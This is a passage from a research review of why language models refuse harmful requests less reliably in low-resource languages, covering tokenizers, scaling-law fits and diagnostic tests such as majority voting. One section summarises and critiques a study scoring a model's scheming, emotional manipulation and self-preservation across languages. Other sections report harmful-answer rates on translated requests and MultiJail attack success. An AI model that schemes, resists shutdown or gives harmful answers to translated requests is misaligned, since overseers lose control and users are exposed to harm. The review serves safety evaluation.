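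Two simple counts predicted difficulty better. For models that read chunks of words, the best predictor was the number of distinct words in the training text. For models that read single letters, it was the length of the text in characters. A language's difficulty therefore depends partly on the units the model reads, which engineers choose. Scarce data may also explain the link with distinct words. The Bibles shared only about 26,000 verses, which may be too few for a model to learn all the units of a language with a large vocabulary. If so, more text would help, and the result is not evidence that some languages stay harder however much text a model gets.

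Inflection could still matter indirectly, since it multiplies the number of distinct words. The two had a correlation of 0.69 in the parliamentary data. Translators' choices also affected the estimates. For the models that read pieces of words, d had a standard deviation of 0.076 across all the Bibles and about 0.05 across the 11 German Bibles alone.

German is among the languages with the most text available for training, while Lithuanian has far less. If the difficulty that remains when training data is equal caused unreliable refusals, they should still appear in German before Lithuanian, because German ranks as harder to learn.

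### Matching the data by content

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) examined word structure again, with many more languages. It compared agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish add a separate piece to a word for each grammatical feature, such as one suffix for the plural and another for the object of a verb. Fusional languages such as English tend to pack several features into one piece.

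Arnett and Bergen's evidence came from 1,989 small transformers, each trained on one of 252 languages. Each language had up to 12 models, which combined three sizes (4.6 to 29.5 million parameters) with four amounts of training text (1 million to 1 billion tokens). At equal token counts, perplexity was higher in the agglutinative languages. Word structure still helped to predict perplexity after they accounted for model size, the amount of data and language family (p = 0.02).

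They then tested three possible causes of the gap. One was that tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places, like splitting *books* into *boo* and *ks*. But in a sample of 22 languages, tokenizers split 66.3% of agglutinative words at the morpheme boundary being tested, compared with 53.3% of fusional words. Languages with better-placed splits also did not have lower perplexity.

Inefficient tokenization was another possible cause. Across 63 languages, the same content took 3.5% more tokens in the agglutinative ones, but the number of tokens did not correlate with perplexity. How evenly a text used the tokenizer's vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for word structure.

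The remaining possibility was that the languages had not really had equal data. To address this, Arnett and Bergen used the byte premium, which is the number of bytes one language needs to express some content divided by the number another language needs. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) introduced the measure and calculated it for 1,155 languages. Much of the premium comes from differences in script, because standard text encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character. Longer words also increase it. Some languages need up to five times as many bytes as English.

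The premium can make a shortage of text much worse than it looks. Suppose a language has a premium of 2.5, so 2.5 gigabytes of its text carry as much content as one gigabyte of English. If a developer has 100 gigabytes of English and 2 gigabytes of this language, the ratio by size is 50 to 1. But those 2 gigabytes carry only as much content as 0.8 gigabytes of English (2 ÷ 2.5), so the ratio by content is 125 to 1.

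Arnett and Bergen tested whether the byte premium explained the gap by using Goldfish, a separate set of single-language models whose makers had scaled the training text by that premium. A language with a premium of 3 got 30 megabytes of text where English got 10. Across 154 languages, the average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that word structure makes no language harder for a model to learn, and that differences in the amount of data explain the gap.

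If they are right, most of the apparent difficulty came from data scarcity that equal token counts had concealed. But Poelman and colleagues argue that the experiment can't support this conclusion. A difference of 8% remained, and a result that narrowly misses significance is not evidence that the groups are equal. With p = 0.077, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one of every 13 repeats even if they were. (The paper also prints a test statistic, t = 1.18, that would give a p-value of about 0.24, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.) However, a few outliers may account for some of the remaining difference, since three of the four languages with perplexities above 300 were agglutinative.

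Poelman and colleagues also point out that the two sets of models differed in more than the byte premium. The languages were different, the tokenizers were trained on different amounts of text, and their vocabularies grew from 32,000 entries to 50,000. Any of these could have narrowed the gap. Isolating the premium's effect would require training two models per language with the same tokenizer, design and test text, one on 10 megabytes of text and the other on 10 megabytes multiplied by the premium.

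Their most damaging objection is that perplexities from different languages are not comparable. Arnett and Bergen used perplexity because it was the only score available for all the models, but their study therefore proves neither that agglutinative languages were harder at equal token counts nor that scaling the data removed the gap.

Poelman and colleagues think word structure may matter after all, because some languages allow more continuations after each token. In parliamentary text from 21 languages, they counted how many different tokens can follow or precede a given token inside a word. The average count was 7.1 for Finnish, 6.7 for Hungarian and 2.1 for English. They did not train models to test whether a higher count makes prediction harder. Mielke and colleagues' finding that Lithuanian is among the easiest languages counts against the idea, since Lithuanian scored 6.3, the same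 as Estonian.

### Tokenizers and the quality of text

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, isolated the tokenizer's effect by training a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each of 54 tokenizers, keeping the model design, corpus and number of training tokens the same. They measured bits per byte, which is safe here because they compared each language only with itself. In all 31 languages, switching tokenizers changed the score by more than chance variation between training runs did.

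The choice of tokenizer generally mattered more in languages with a smaller share of the training text (a correlation of −0.52). Leaving a language out of the sample used to build the tokenizer also made prediction worse in every language, and the harm tended to be greater where training text was scarce. A poor tokenizer and a shortage of text therefore seem to worsen each other's effects. However, the languages with less text also tended to have different scripts, and Meister and colleagues could not separate the effect of script from that of scarce text.

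Giving low-resource languages a larger share of the tokenizer's sample made prediction in those languages worse, especially when the model saw the same training text repeatedly. One possible reason is that extra vocabulary entries are of little use if the model rarely sees them in training. Of the 54 tokenizers, 16 were each best for at least one language, so a developer who picks a tokenizer by its average score may leave some languages worse off than they need to be.

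Equal amounts of text can also differ in quality. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web text in English, French or both. On six tests of common sense and general knowledge, the English-only model scored 56.3% and the bilingual model 53.5%. They then repeated the experiment with better English text and its French translation, so that both halves of the bilingual training data had the same content and quality. This time, the bilingual model came within one percentage point of the English-only model.

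The gap that closed was between a bilingual model and a single-language one, not between French and English. In the first experiment, the French-only model scored 49.0% on the French tests, and the study doesn't establish why. Equal data quality did not always close the gap. After about a seventh of the training steps, the bilingual model still trailed by 2 to 2.5 points. In a Chinese version, the bilingual model trailed by about a point on a Chinese exam, and models trained on translated English pages did worse because those pages covered less of the exam's material. Translated text can be fluent but lack the local knowledge that speakers of the language write about.

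Shani and colleagues use this kind of evidence to argue that design choices are to blame for gaps between languages. The gaps often shrink when researchers correct for how text is split, how it is encoded and how much of it the model sees. For example, tokenizers that follow the structure of words reduce the penalty for languages with many case endings. Their survey draws partly on Arnett and Bergen, so it doesn't independently confirm Arnett and Bergen's result, and some difficulty may remain even when a gap shrinks. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether models can learn all languages equally well.

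### Evidence that some languages are harder

The largest study to find lasting differences is Koplenig and Wolfer (2023), *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*. It analysed texts in 1,293 languages and unexpectedly found that models tend to have more difficulty learning widely spoken languages. It checked this result on parallel Bible verses, using 5,000 from the New Testament in 504 languages and 15,000 from the Old Testament in 138.

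For the Bible test, the researchers divided the verses into ten parts, held one back, and trained seven kinds of model on one more part at a time. After each step, they measured how many bits per verse the model needed to encode the held-back part. A language counted as harder if this number kept falling steeply as text was added, because a model that has learned a language quickly has less left to gain. By this measure, languages with more speakers were harder. This held for nearly all the models and after corrections for family relationships and geography. The number of speakers typically explained about 8% of the variation in difficulty for the New Testament and 22% for the Old.

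These results challenge the idea that all languages are equally easy for a model, but they don't explain why models do badly in low-resource languages. If widely spoken languages are harder to learn, difficulty should mostly hurt languages such as English and Mandarin. This inference is loose, because some widely spoken languages, such as Yoruba, have little text. The models were also tiny, with at most 6.5 million parameters, and even the Old Testament sample is very small by pretraining standards.

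The Bible test also measures how much text a language needs, but not whether some prediction error would remain with unlimited data and model size. To estimate that remaining error, called the irreducible loss, researchers have to extend the learning curve.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model learns languages that no human community could speak. They altered English in various ways, for example with grammatical rules that depend on counting words, and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each version. The model learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

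The hardest version shuffled the words at random. This difficulty is intrinsic, since no amount of text can teach a model to predict a random order, but it has little bearing on Tajik or Yoruba, whose word order is not random. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reviews this line of work and concludes that models learn many impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that the hard ones are just more complex or more random. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extends the test beyond English and finds that each natural language is about as easy to learn as its own impossible variants. If models can learn unnatural grammars this easily, the much smaller differences between real grammars seem unlikely to prevent learning.

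### From prediction to refusal

Even if every language were equally learnable, models might not refuse harmful requests equally well in all of them. The experiments above measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it refuses such requests. A model could predict Tajik as well as English but lack safety examples in Tajik, so its refusals there would depend on how well its English safety training carried over. Refusal can also vary within one language, as it did when Akinode and colleagues moved the scenarios in English prompts to African settings.

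Even if some languages are harder to learn, models would not necessarily refuse less reliably in them. A prediction score averages over every token in a text, including word endings and function words that have no bearing on whether a request is harmful. A model might need 28% more bits for a Hungarian sentence than for an English one and still understand that the sentence is a request for help with a robbery. None of these studies shows how much a given difference in surprisal would lower the refusal rate, if at all.

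## Can learning curves separate lasting difficulty from a shortage of data?

In principle they can. Instead of comparing languages at a single amount of text, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts, fit a formula to the results, and extend it to amounts that nobody has collected. The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

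L is the loss, the model's average surprisal on test text. N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows, at rates set by the exponents α and β. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited data and model size. Every language has some, because even a perfect model cannot always predict the next word.

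Two languages can trail English by the same amount for different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Invented loss | English | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Model-size term | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Data term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total with ten times the data | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Language X trails because of its irreducible loss, and language Y because of its data term. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data multiplies the data term by 10^−0.3, or about a half. The gap for Y shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, and another tenfold increase would halve it again, while the gap for X stays at 0.4.

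E captures only one form of intrinsic difficulty, the floor. Comparing E alone would miss a language that needs more text to reach the same level, because its E is ordinary but its B is higher or its β is lower. With β at 0.3, a language whose B is twice that of English needs about ten times as much data to bring its data term down to the English level (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10). Part of this extra data requirement may come from the tokenizer. If it splits the same content into 2.5 times as many tokens, B rises by about 32%, even if the model learns just as much from each sentence.

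Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so it can't substitute for adding text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports tests of Gopher, an early large model, and smaller models in the same family on two sets of tweets, one closer to African American English and one closer to White Americans' usage. Perplexity was higher on the first set at every model size. It fell at about the same rate on both sets as the models grew, so the gap did not close. This result is compatible with both a shortage of dialect text and a higher E.

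### Counting the data that helps

For a low-resource language, the number of training tokens is a poor measure of D. The model may read the same small collection many times, and it may also learn from text in other languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, replaced D with effective data, which allows for both. They ran 774 training experiments on web text, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and tested them in 48 languages. Some models learned one language, some learned two, and the broadest learned about 420. For a target language t,

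effective data = S(Dₜ) + τ₁S(D₁) + τ₂S(D₂) + τ₃S(D₃) + τₒS(Dₒ).

The first term counts text in the target language, the next three count text in the languages that most often accompany it in training, and the last counts everything else. Each weight τ is how much a token of the other text is worth compared with a token of the target language.

The function S discounts repetition. If a language has U distinct tokens and the model reads D tokens in total, S equals D during the first pass. After that,

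S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ],

where λ sets how fast rereading loses its value. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the language has 1 billion distinct tokens. Four passes then count as about 2.6 billion tokens, and no amount of rereading ever counts as more than 3 billion.

This ceiling matters because a model that has exhausted its text stops improving while D keeps rising, which looks like a high E in the ordinary formula. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to 26,300 loss measurements from models covering up to 200 languages, then used it to predict the losses of a larger model trained for longer. Allowing for repetition cut the typical error from 0.32 to 0.17. Without the discount, the largest errors came in the languages whose text was repeated most in training.

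The weights for other languages matter too. Longpre and colleagues scored their predictions for the largest multilingual models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The score was −0.75 when they counted only text in the target language and 0.89 when they also counted text in the other languages.

### Shared script

To find out which languages help each other, Longpre and colleagues trained models on even mixes of two languages and counted how many tokens each needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion. A pair scores 0 if the mixed model needs twice as many tokens, which means the second language neither helps nor hurts, and −0.2 if it needs 2.2 times as many. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for those that do not, so mixing usually slowed learning, but less when the languages shared a script. The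 researchers measured fewer than 100 of the 1,444 pairings directly and estimated the rest from an experiment that needed less compute.

Longpre and colleagues suggest the main reason is that languages with the same script can use the same tokens. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tokens alone by training models on two copies of English that differed only in having separate tokens. The training text included invented facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Training on a fact in one copy did not measurably help the models answer questions about it in the other. When the researchers made the two copies share half of each token's internal representation, training on a fact in one copy was worth 83% as much as training on it in the other. Separate tokens can therefore block transfer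 even when grammar, content and the amount of text are identical.

Training on a second language can also improve a model's predictions without transferring much knowledge between the languages. In Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic model, training on both languages slightly improved prediction, but training on a fact in one language helped only about 1% as much with that fact in the other. Weights estimated from loss may therefore overstate what a low-resource language gains from English, including any knowledge of what is dangerous.

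### What the fitted curves show

For models trained on a single language, the curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili were nearly parallel. Longpre and colleagues conclude that more text and larger models bring similar improvements in all six. The Hindi and Swahili curves bent upward at the far end, which they attribute to repeated training text. Their collection has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili.

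A high floor would also make a curve flatten early, so the shape alone can't rule one out. The fitted values of E should show whether the floor is high. The table gives them for three set-ups, with the exponent in brackets. Within each fit, the exponent is the same for model size and data.

| Language | Own tokenizer, own text | Multilingual tokenizer, own text | Multilingual tokenizer and text |
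|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.67 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.63) | 0.00 (0.16) |
| French | 0.76 (0.64) | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.00 (0.19) |
| Russian | 0.82 (0.63) | 0.76 (0.49) | 0.00 (0.20) |
| Chinese | 1.08 (0.46) | 1.18 (0.49) | 0.39 (0.21) |
| Hindi | 0.52 (0.39) | 0.63 (0.43) | 0.00 (0.18) |
| Swahili | 0.00 (0.26) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.18) |

These numbers can't be taken as evidence that the low-resource languages are not inherently harder, even though Hindi and Swahili have the lowest irreducible loss whenever a model learns one language. Longpre and colleagues interpret E as the unpredictability of natural text, so a value of zero would mean that an ideal model could predict Swahili perfectly. The E for English ranges from 0.00 to 0.83, although the language is the same throughout. The exponents in the first column, which range from 0.26 to 0.64, are also hard to reconcile with similar returns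 in every language.

The first-column formulas can be very inaccurate when extended. For an unlimited model and as much distinct text as English has, they give a loss of about 0.70 for English and 0.14 for Swahili. It is implausible that Swahili is so much more predictable. The calculation extends the Swahili curve to 3,600 times as much text as the collection contains.

### Why E is so hard to estimate

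Changes in E and β can offset each other. In this invented example, two formulas describe the same language, with D in billions of tokens.

| Tokens (billions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 1/D^0.3 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1.5/D^0.178 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The two formulas differ by at most about 0.015 up to 8 billion tokens, which is less than the typical error of 0.033 that Dag and colleagues' best formula makes on models left out of the fit. Yet the first formula implies that the language has a floor of 0.5, and the second implies that it has none. Finding out which is right would take far more text than a low-resource language has.

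Swahili is a severe case. Longpre and colleagues note that even measuring loss every 1,000 training steps would give them few measurements, and sometimes none, before the text began to repeat. At their batch sizes, 1,000 steps use about 0.5 billion tokens for the smallest models and 4.2 billion for those with 2 billion parameters or more. A small model would yield one measurement on fresh Swahili text, while a large one would read all of the text five times before its first measurement. The Swahili curve therefore depends heavily on the repetition discount being right.

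Fitting several languages together can make the estimates more stable. Dag and colleagues gave each language its own E, A and B but made all languages share the exponents. This limits how far the parameters can trade off against each other, but it also assumes that β is the same for every language. If one language needs more data than another, only B can then capture the difference correctly, and if the exponents do differ, the error will distort B or E. They also restricted E to a set range for each language. They used the formula to plan training rather than to rank languages by difficulty, although their code includes the fitted values.

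The test text also affects E. Both teams mainly tested on web pages held back from training, which differ in content between languages. If the Swahili pages contain more boilerplate than the English ones, Swahili will have a lower E for reasons unrelated to its grammar. Longpre and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which used translations of the same sentences. Both teams also adjusted the loss to reduce the tokenizer's influence, but the changes in E between the first two columns of the table suggest that some of that influence, or a lot of noise, remains.

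Researchers do not even agree on whether text in other languages can lower the floor. In *ATLAS*, such text counts as extra data, so it can't change E. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, instead multiply the whole formula, including E, by a factor that depends on the mix of languages:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × Θ^−γ.

Θ is higher when the mix contains more text that helps the target language. In one comparison, half the training text was Chinese and nearly all the rest was either Spanish or Japanese. The model with more Japanese did better on Chinese, probably because the two languages share many written words. Japanese text reduces a shortage of data under the first formula, and also reduces the irreducible loss on Chinese under the second. Each formula fits its own experiments well, so a good fit does not show that the terms correspond to separate causes.

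Languages that share a model also compete for its parameters. Longpre and colleagues estimate that going from one language to 50, with the same amount of text per language, raises the model-size term by about 54% and lowers the data term by about 14%. How much the languages compete depends on the model's design. Dag and colleagues compared ordinary models with ones that contain 32 alternative sub-networks, or "experts", and use one for each token. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss in the original 12 by 0.080 in the ordinary models and by 0.014 in the models with experts. A gap of this kind would remain even with equal data, but a different design could remove most of it.

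### Correlations across languages

No one has fitted learning curves for the chatbots whose refusals researchers test, so most studies compare languages within a finished model. Models tend to refuse harmful requests less often in languages with a smaller share of the web, but script, language family, translation quality and the number of tokens needed to encode the same text often vary with that share too.

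Statistical adjustment can separate these features only if enough languages break the pattern. Yoruba does, because it uses the Latin alphabet but has little text, and so does Japanese, which has its own script and a lot of text. In a sample of about 20 languages, the result would depend on a handful of such languages. Adjusting for the number of pieces a tokenizer splits words into can also hide some of the effect of scarce text, because scarcity is one reason words get split into many pieces.

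Comparing models in the same languages is more informative, because each language's grammar, script and share of the web stay fixed. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested recent open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. The figures were 0.5% and 0.4% for Qwen3.5-27B, and 13.0% and 5.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Neither web share nor the languages themselves can explain these differences between the models on their own, so the differences must depend on what each developer did. Qwen's rates are so close to zero, though, that harder requests might still reveal a gap.

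*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of correlations. The study tested Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing cooperative. One AI model drew it into long conversations, and another scored its behaviour from 1 to 10 in five categories, such as emotional manipulation and self-preservation. The average score was 2.1 in both English and Chinese, and between 2.6 and 3.2 in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Scores in those four languages averaged 34.2% higher than in English and Chinese.

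Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of each language the model saw in pretraining. They inferred from technical reports that English and Chinese dominate, because Qwen's developers do not publish the amounts. They grouped the other four languages together, including Spanish, which has as much text and tooling as almost any language. They acknowledge that translation and a biased judge could contribute to the difference. English and Chinese may also have received the most safety training.

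The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The p-value of 0.019 comes from shuffling 30 scores, one for each combination of language and category, as if they were independent. But coverage varies only between languages, and there are only 15 ways to choose two of the six as the high-coverage pair. The study found a perfect separation between the two groups, but this would happen by chance once in 15 times (p = 0.067). Much of the gap also comes from one category, self-preservation. Without it, the gap falls to about 18%.

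### What a curve for refusal would need

A formula for the learning curve of refusal would need at least two data terms, one for general text and one for safety examples, with separate weights for how much of each carries over from other languages. These weights seem to vary between models. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that after safety training in high-resource languages alone, 23% of MultiJail attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B but only 4% against Gemma-2-9B. The formula would also have to let the value of each kind of data depend on the amount of the other, since safety examples may do little without enough general text.

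Refusal rates are also harder to fit than loss. Researchers need a second curve for harmless requests, to catch models that refuse everything. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tracks both rates at successive points in safety training but doesn't fit a formula to them. A refusal rate also cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off as it approaches that limit. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, warn that steady progress on a bounded score can look like saturation, which could be mistaken for a floor when comparing languages.

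Each reply is scored only as refused or not refused, so measured refusal rates are noisy. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a Brazilian Portuguese model, reports how refusal changed with the share of general examples in safety training. As the share rose from 40% to 60%, the refusal rate went from 93.8% to 87.5% and back to 93.8%. Each point used 16 harmful prompts, so each change amounts to one reply. If the true refusal rate is 80%, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 16 prompts and still 1.8 points with 500.

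The amount of data must also be the only thing that changes. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) varied the safety data for a small Qwen model from 100 examples to about 63,000. The paper notes that the larger sets generally meant more training steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

No published study appears to have fitted a curve for refusal across languages. The nearest equivalent is Wu and Wei's work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained probes on 20 models, using 32 to 1 million labelled examples for tasks such as recognising harmful requests. Their formula for the error of one type of probe is

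error = F + (0.5 − F) × B/(B + D√N),

where D is the number of examples, F is the floor for a model with N parameters, and 0.5 is the error from guessing. For Qwen2.5 models on a task of telling true statements from false ones, each doubling of model size lowered the floor by about 14%. The smallest model needed 8,200 examples to get halfway to its floor, and the largest needed 240.

These results suggest that safety-related measures can follow regular curves. But a probe can detect a harmful request that the model goes on to answer, and the formula has no term for language. Fitting a formula for refusal would take 12 pretraining runs and 48 rounds of safety training for each language, even with a coarse grid of three model sizes, four amounts of general text and four amounts of safety data.

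## Does the model misunderstand the request or answer it unreliably?

Nobody has trained the sets of models needed to plot a learning curve for refusal, so researchers mostly have to work with finished models. Some useful tests need only a model's answers, so they also work on commercial chatbots. These tests can show whether the model misunderstands a harmful request, understands it and consistently answers it, or understands it and refuses only some of the time.

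If the model misunderstands a request, that suggests it has a weak grasp of the language, which could be because it had too little pretraining text in that language or because the language is intrinsically harder to learn. None of these tests can separate those two causes. If the model understands a harmful request but doesn't refuse it, that suggests it was trained on too few safety examples in the language or that its English safety training carried over poorly.

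A detailed, relevant answer to a harmful request is evidence that the model understood most of it. Misunderstanding is more likely to produce deflections, which replaced about half of the refusals that GPT-4 lost in low-resource languages. But a model can understand the topic of a request and miss the words that make it harmful, so a relevant answer doesn't prove that the model understood all of it.

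### Asking the same question many times

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, studied why models can answer a factual question in one language but not in another. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was established. In Hindi, the language of the only Wikipedia page about it, the model correctly answered 1992. In other languages, its answers varied widely but centred on roughly the right year. The model seemed to have the information in those languages too, but with less confidence.

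They describe this with a standard formula for the probability of each possible answer k:

pₖ = e^(αzₖ) / Σⱼ e^(αzⱼ).

Here zₖ is the model's score for the answer, and α sets how strongly a higher score raises an answer's probability. An error is unbiased if changing the language only lowers α. The answer that scored highest in the original language is then still the most likely, but by a smaller margin. An error is biased if a different answer has become the most likely.

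Researchers can distinguish biased from unbiased errors by sampling many answers to the same request and keeping the most common one. As the number of samples grows, this vote more reliably selects the answer the model is most likely to give. Unbiased errors disappear because that answer is the best one, while biased errors remain because it is wrong.

Turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is not a good substitute for voting. Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature, but at a temperature of zero it gave 1986 every time.

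Piratla and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on two benchmarks. The first, ECLeKTic, has questions about facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of 12 languages. The second has multiple-choice questions with options in a mixture of languages. The researchers estimate that any error was unbiased for about 90% of the examples in the first benchmark and 95% in the second.

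The estimates of 90 to 95% cover all examples, including those on which the languages never disagreed, so they aren't the share of errors that voting would fix. If the answers matched on 80% of questions from the start and voting fixed half of the rest, the estimate would be 90%. The ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year provide better evidence. After voting, accuracy on them no longer differed significantly between the original language and the others for three of the four models compared.

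When Piratla and colleagues checked some of the remaining disagreements, they found translation errors, such as a festival called "Rock Basement" that had become "Rock Cellar". They caution that their conclusions may apply only to languages well represented in training. ECLeKTic includes Hebrew, Hindi and Indonesian, but no language with as little training data as Tajik or Yoruba.

### Voting on refusals

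Researchers could apply the same method to refusals by sending each harmful prompt to the model, say, 11 times and recording whether at least six of the replies were refusals. If the replies are independent, the results depend on the chance that each one is a refusal.

| Chance that one reply is a refusal | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of 11 are refusals | 1% | 25% | 75% | 99% |
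| Chance that most of 101 are refusals | 0% | 2% | 98% | 100% |

Suppose two models each refuse 60% of harmful prompts in some language. One has a 60% chance of refusing any given prompt, so taking the majority of 11 replies raises its refusal rate to 75%, and larger votes raise it further. The other always refuses the same 60% of prompts and never refuses the rest, so voting changes nothing. Sampling only one reply per prompt can't distinguish these models.

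If a majority vote over repeated answers restores refusal, the model probably understands the prompts and has learned to refuse them, but its tendency to refuse is too weak. A persistent failure is harder to interpret, because the model could fail every time either because it misunderstands the request or because it never learned to refuse it in that language. Matched harmless prompts also need a vote, because if the model has a 60% chance of refusing those too, voting will raise both refusal rates without making the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

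Some published averages are too low for unbiased error to explain. Lowering α can reduce a refusal rate of 95% to 81% or 68%, but never below 50% if the only alternative is not refusing, because refusal remains the more likely outcome. If deflections count as a third outcome, the limit is one in three. Qwen2.5-14B refused nearly all harmful prompts in English but only about 8% in Tajik, so refusal can't have remained the most likely response for most of these prompts.

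Claude Haiku 4.5 had a refusal rate of 83% in Swahili and 20% in Yoruba. A weaker version of its tendency to refuse in English could explain the Swahili rate but not the Yoruba rate. Even in Swahili, the model may instead have refused some prompts every time and others never.

No published study appears to have compared languages by taking a majority vote over repeated replies to see whether the model refuses, so the method remains a proposal. The closest work, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), does not compare languages. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four temperatures. On average, about a quarter of the prompts drew replies with different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label 92.5% of the time.

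Refusals in a language could appear unstable only because the judge labels replies in that language inconsistently. Larsen found that the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. This happened for 9 of the 154 prompts to which Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the same reply five times, compared with 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama. Submitting each reply to the judge several times would show how much of the instability comes from the judge.

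Voting is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for measuring the risk to users, since someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If a model refuses 60% of the time, five attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one reply that isn't a refusal.

### Harmless questions in the same language

Researchers can also check whether the model understands harmless questions in the language. If it does but still answers harmful ones, it doesn't have a general comprehension problem. If it misunderstands harmless questions and also fails to refuse harmful ones, a weak grasp of the language could explain the missing refusals, though the model may also have been trained on too few safety examples.

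The harmless questions have to be hard enough to reveal a difference. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on five kinds of logic puzzle in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil, Telugu and Chinese. The puzzles come from short templates, so native speakers could check the translations and the researchers could make each puzzle as long as they liked. In one kind, the model must work out which room someone ends up in after using a series of keys.

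In every language, all the models solved nearly every simple puzzle and failed the hardest ones. Their performance differed between languages only on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the room puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash trailed its English score by up to about 53 percentage points in Hindi and 48 in Japanese. When the researchers translated templates from the weakest languages back into English, two Gemini models did about as well as on the original English puzzles, so translation errors probably don't explain the gaps.

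The gap between languages can be largest on puzzles of medium length. As a simplified example, suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time in English and 99.5% in another language. On a one-step puzzle, the gap is 0.4 points. With 200 steps, the model solves 82% of the puzzles in English and 37% in the other language, a gap of 45 points. With 5,000 steps, it solves almost none in either language.

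An easy control can therefore miss a real weakness, but a control that is too hard can suggest comprehension problems that don't affect the harmful requests. Most harmful requests in these tests are a sentence or two long, and a model that fails to follow a 300-step puzzle in Hindi may still understand a short Hindi request. The harmless questions should match the harmful ones in length and vocabulary.

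The gaps also did not simply follow the amount of text available in each language. Gemini 3 Flash trailed badly in Japanese on the room puzzle, even though there is a lot of Japanese text. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did about 25 points better in Chinese than in English on a puzzle about finding the shortest path between two people.

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (Da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested ordinary reading comprehension in five 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models read human translations, in 18 languages, of English articles from a Jehovah's Witnesses library. The questions and answers stayed in English, so a model could not lose points for writing the other language badly. The main score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the words of each answer matched a reference answer.

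The average score was 0.456 in English and 0.078 lower across 16 other languages, a drop of about 17%. Portuguese, a separate baseline, had a gap with English of 0.061. Swahili had a smaller gap, about 0.045, although it has far less text than Portuguese. Across languages, resource class still predicted the gap fairly well (a correlation of −0.59), but the results were inconclusive on whether the number of tokens needed to encode the text also predicted it.

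Da Silva and Eicher compared four models' scores on 36 questions with and without the article. Having the article raised the average score by 0.147 in English and 0.090 in Swahili, but by only 0.006 in Fon, a language of Benin. This suggests that the models got almost nothing from the Fon articles. If the same models answered harmful requests less safely in Fon than in English, misunderstanding would be a plausible explanation, more so than for a similar gap in Swahili.

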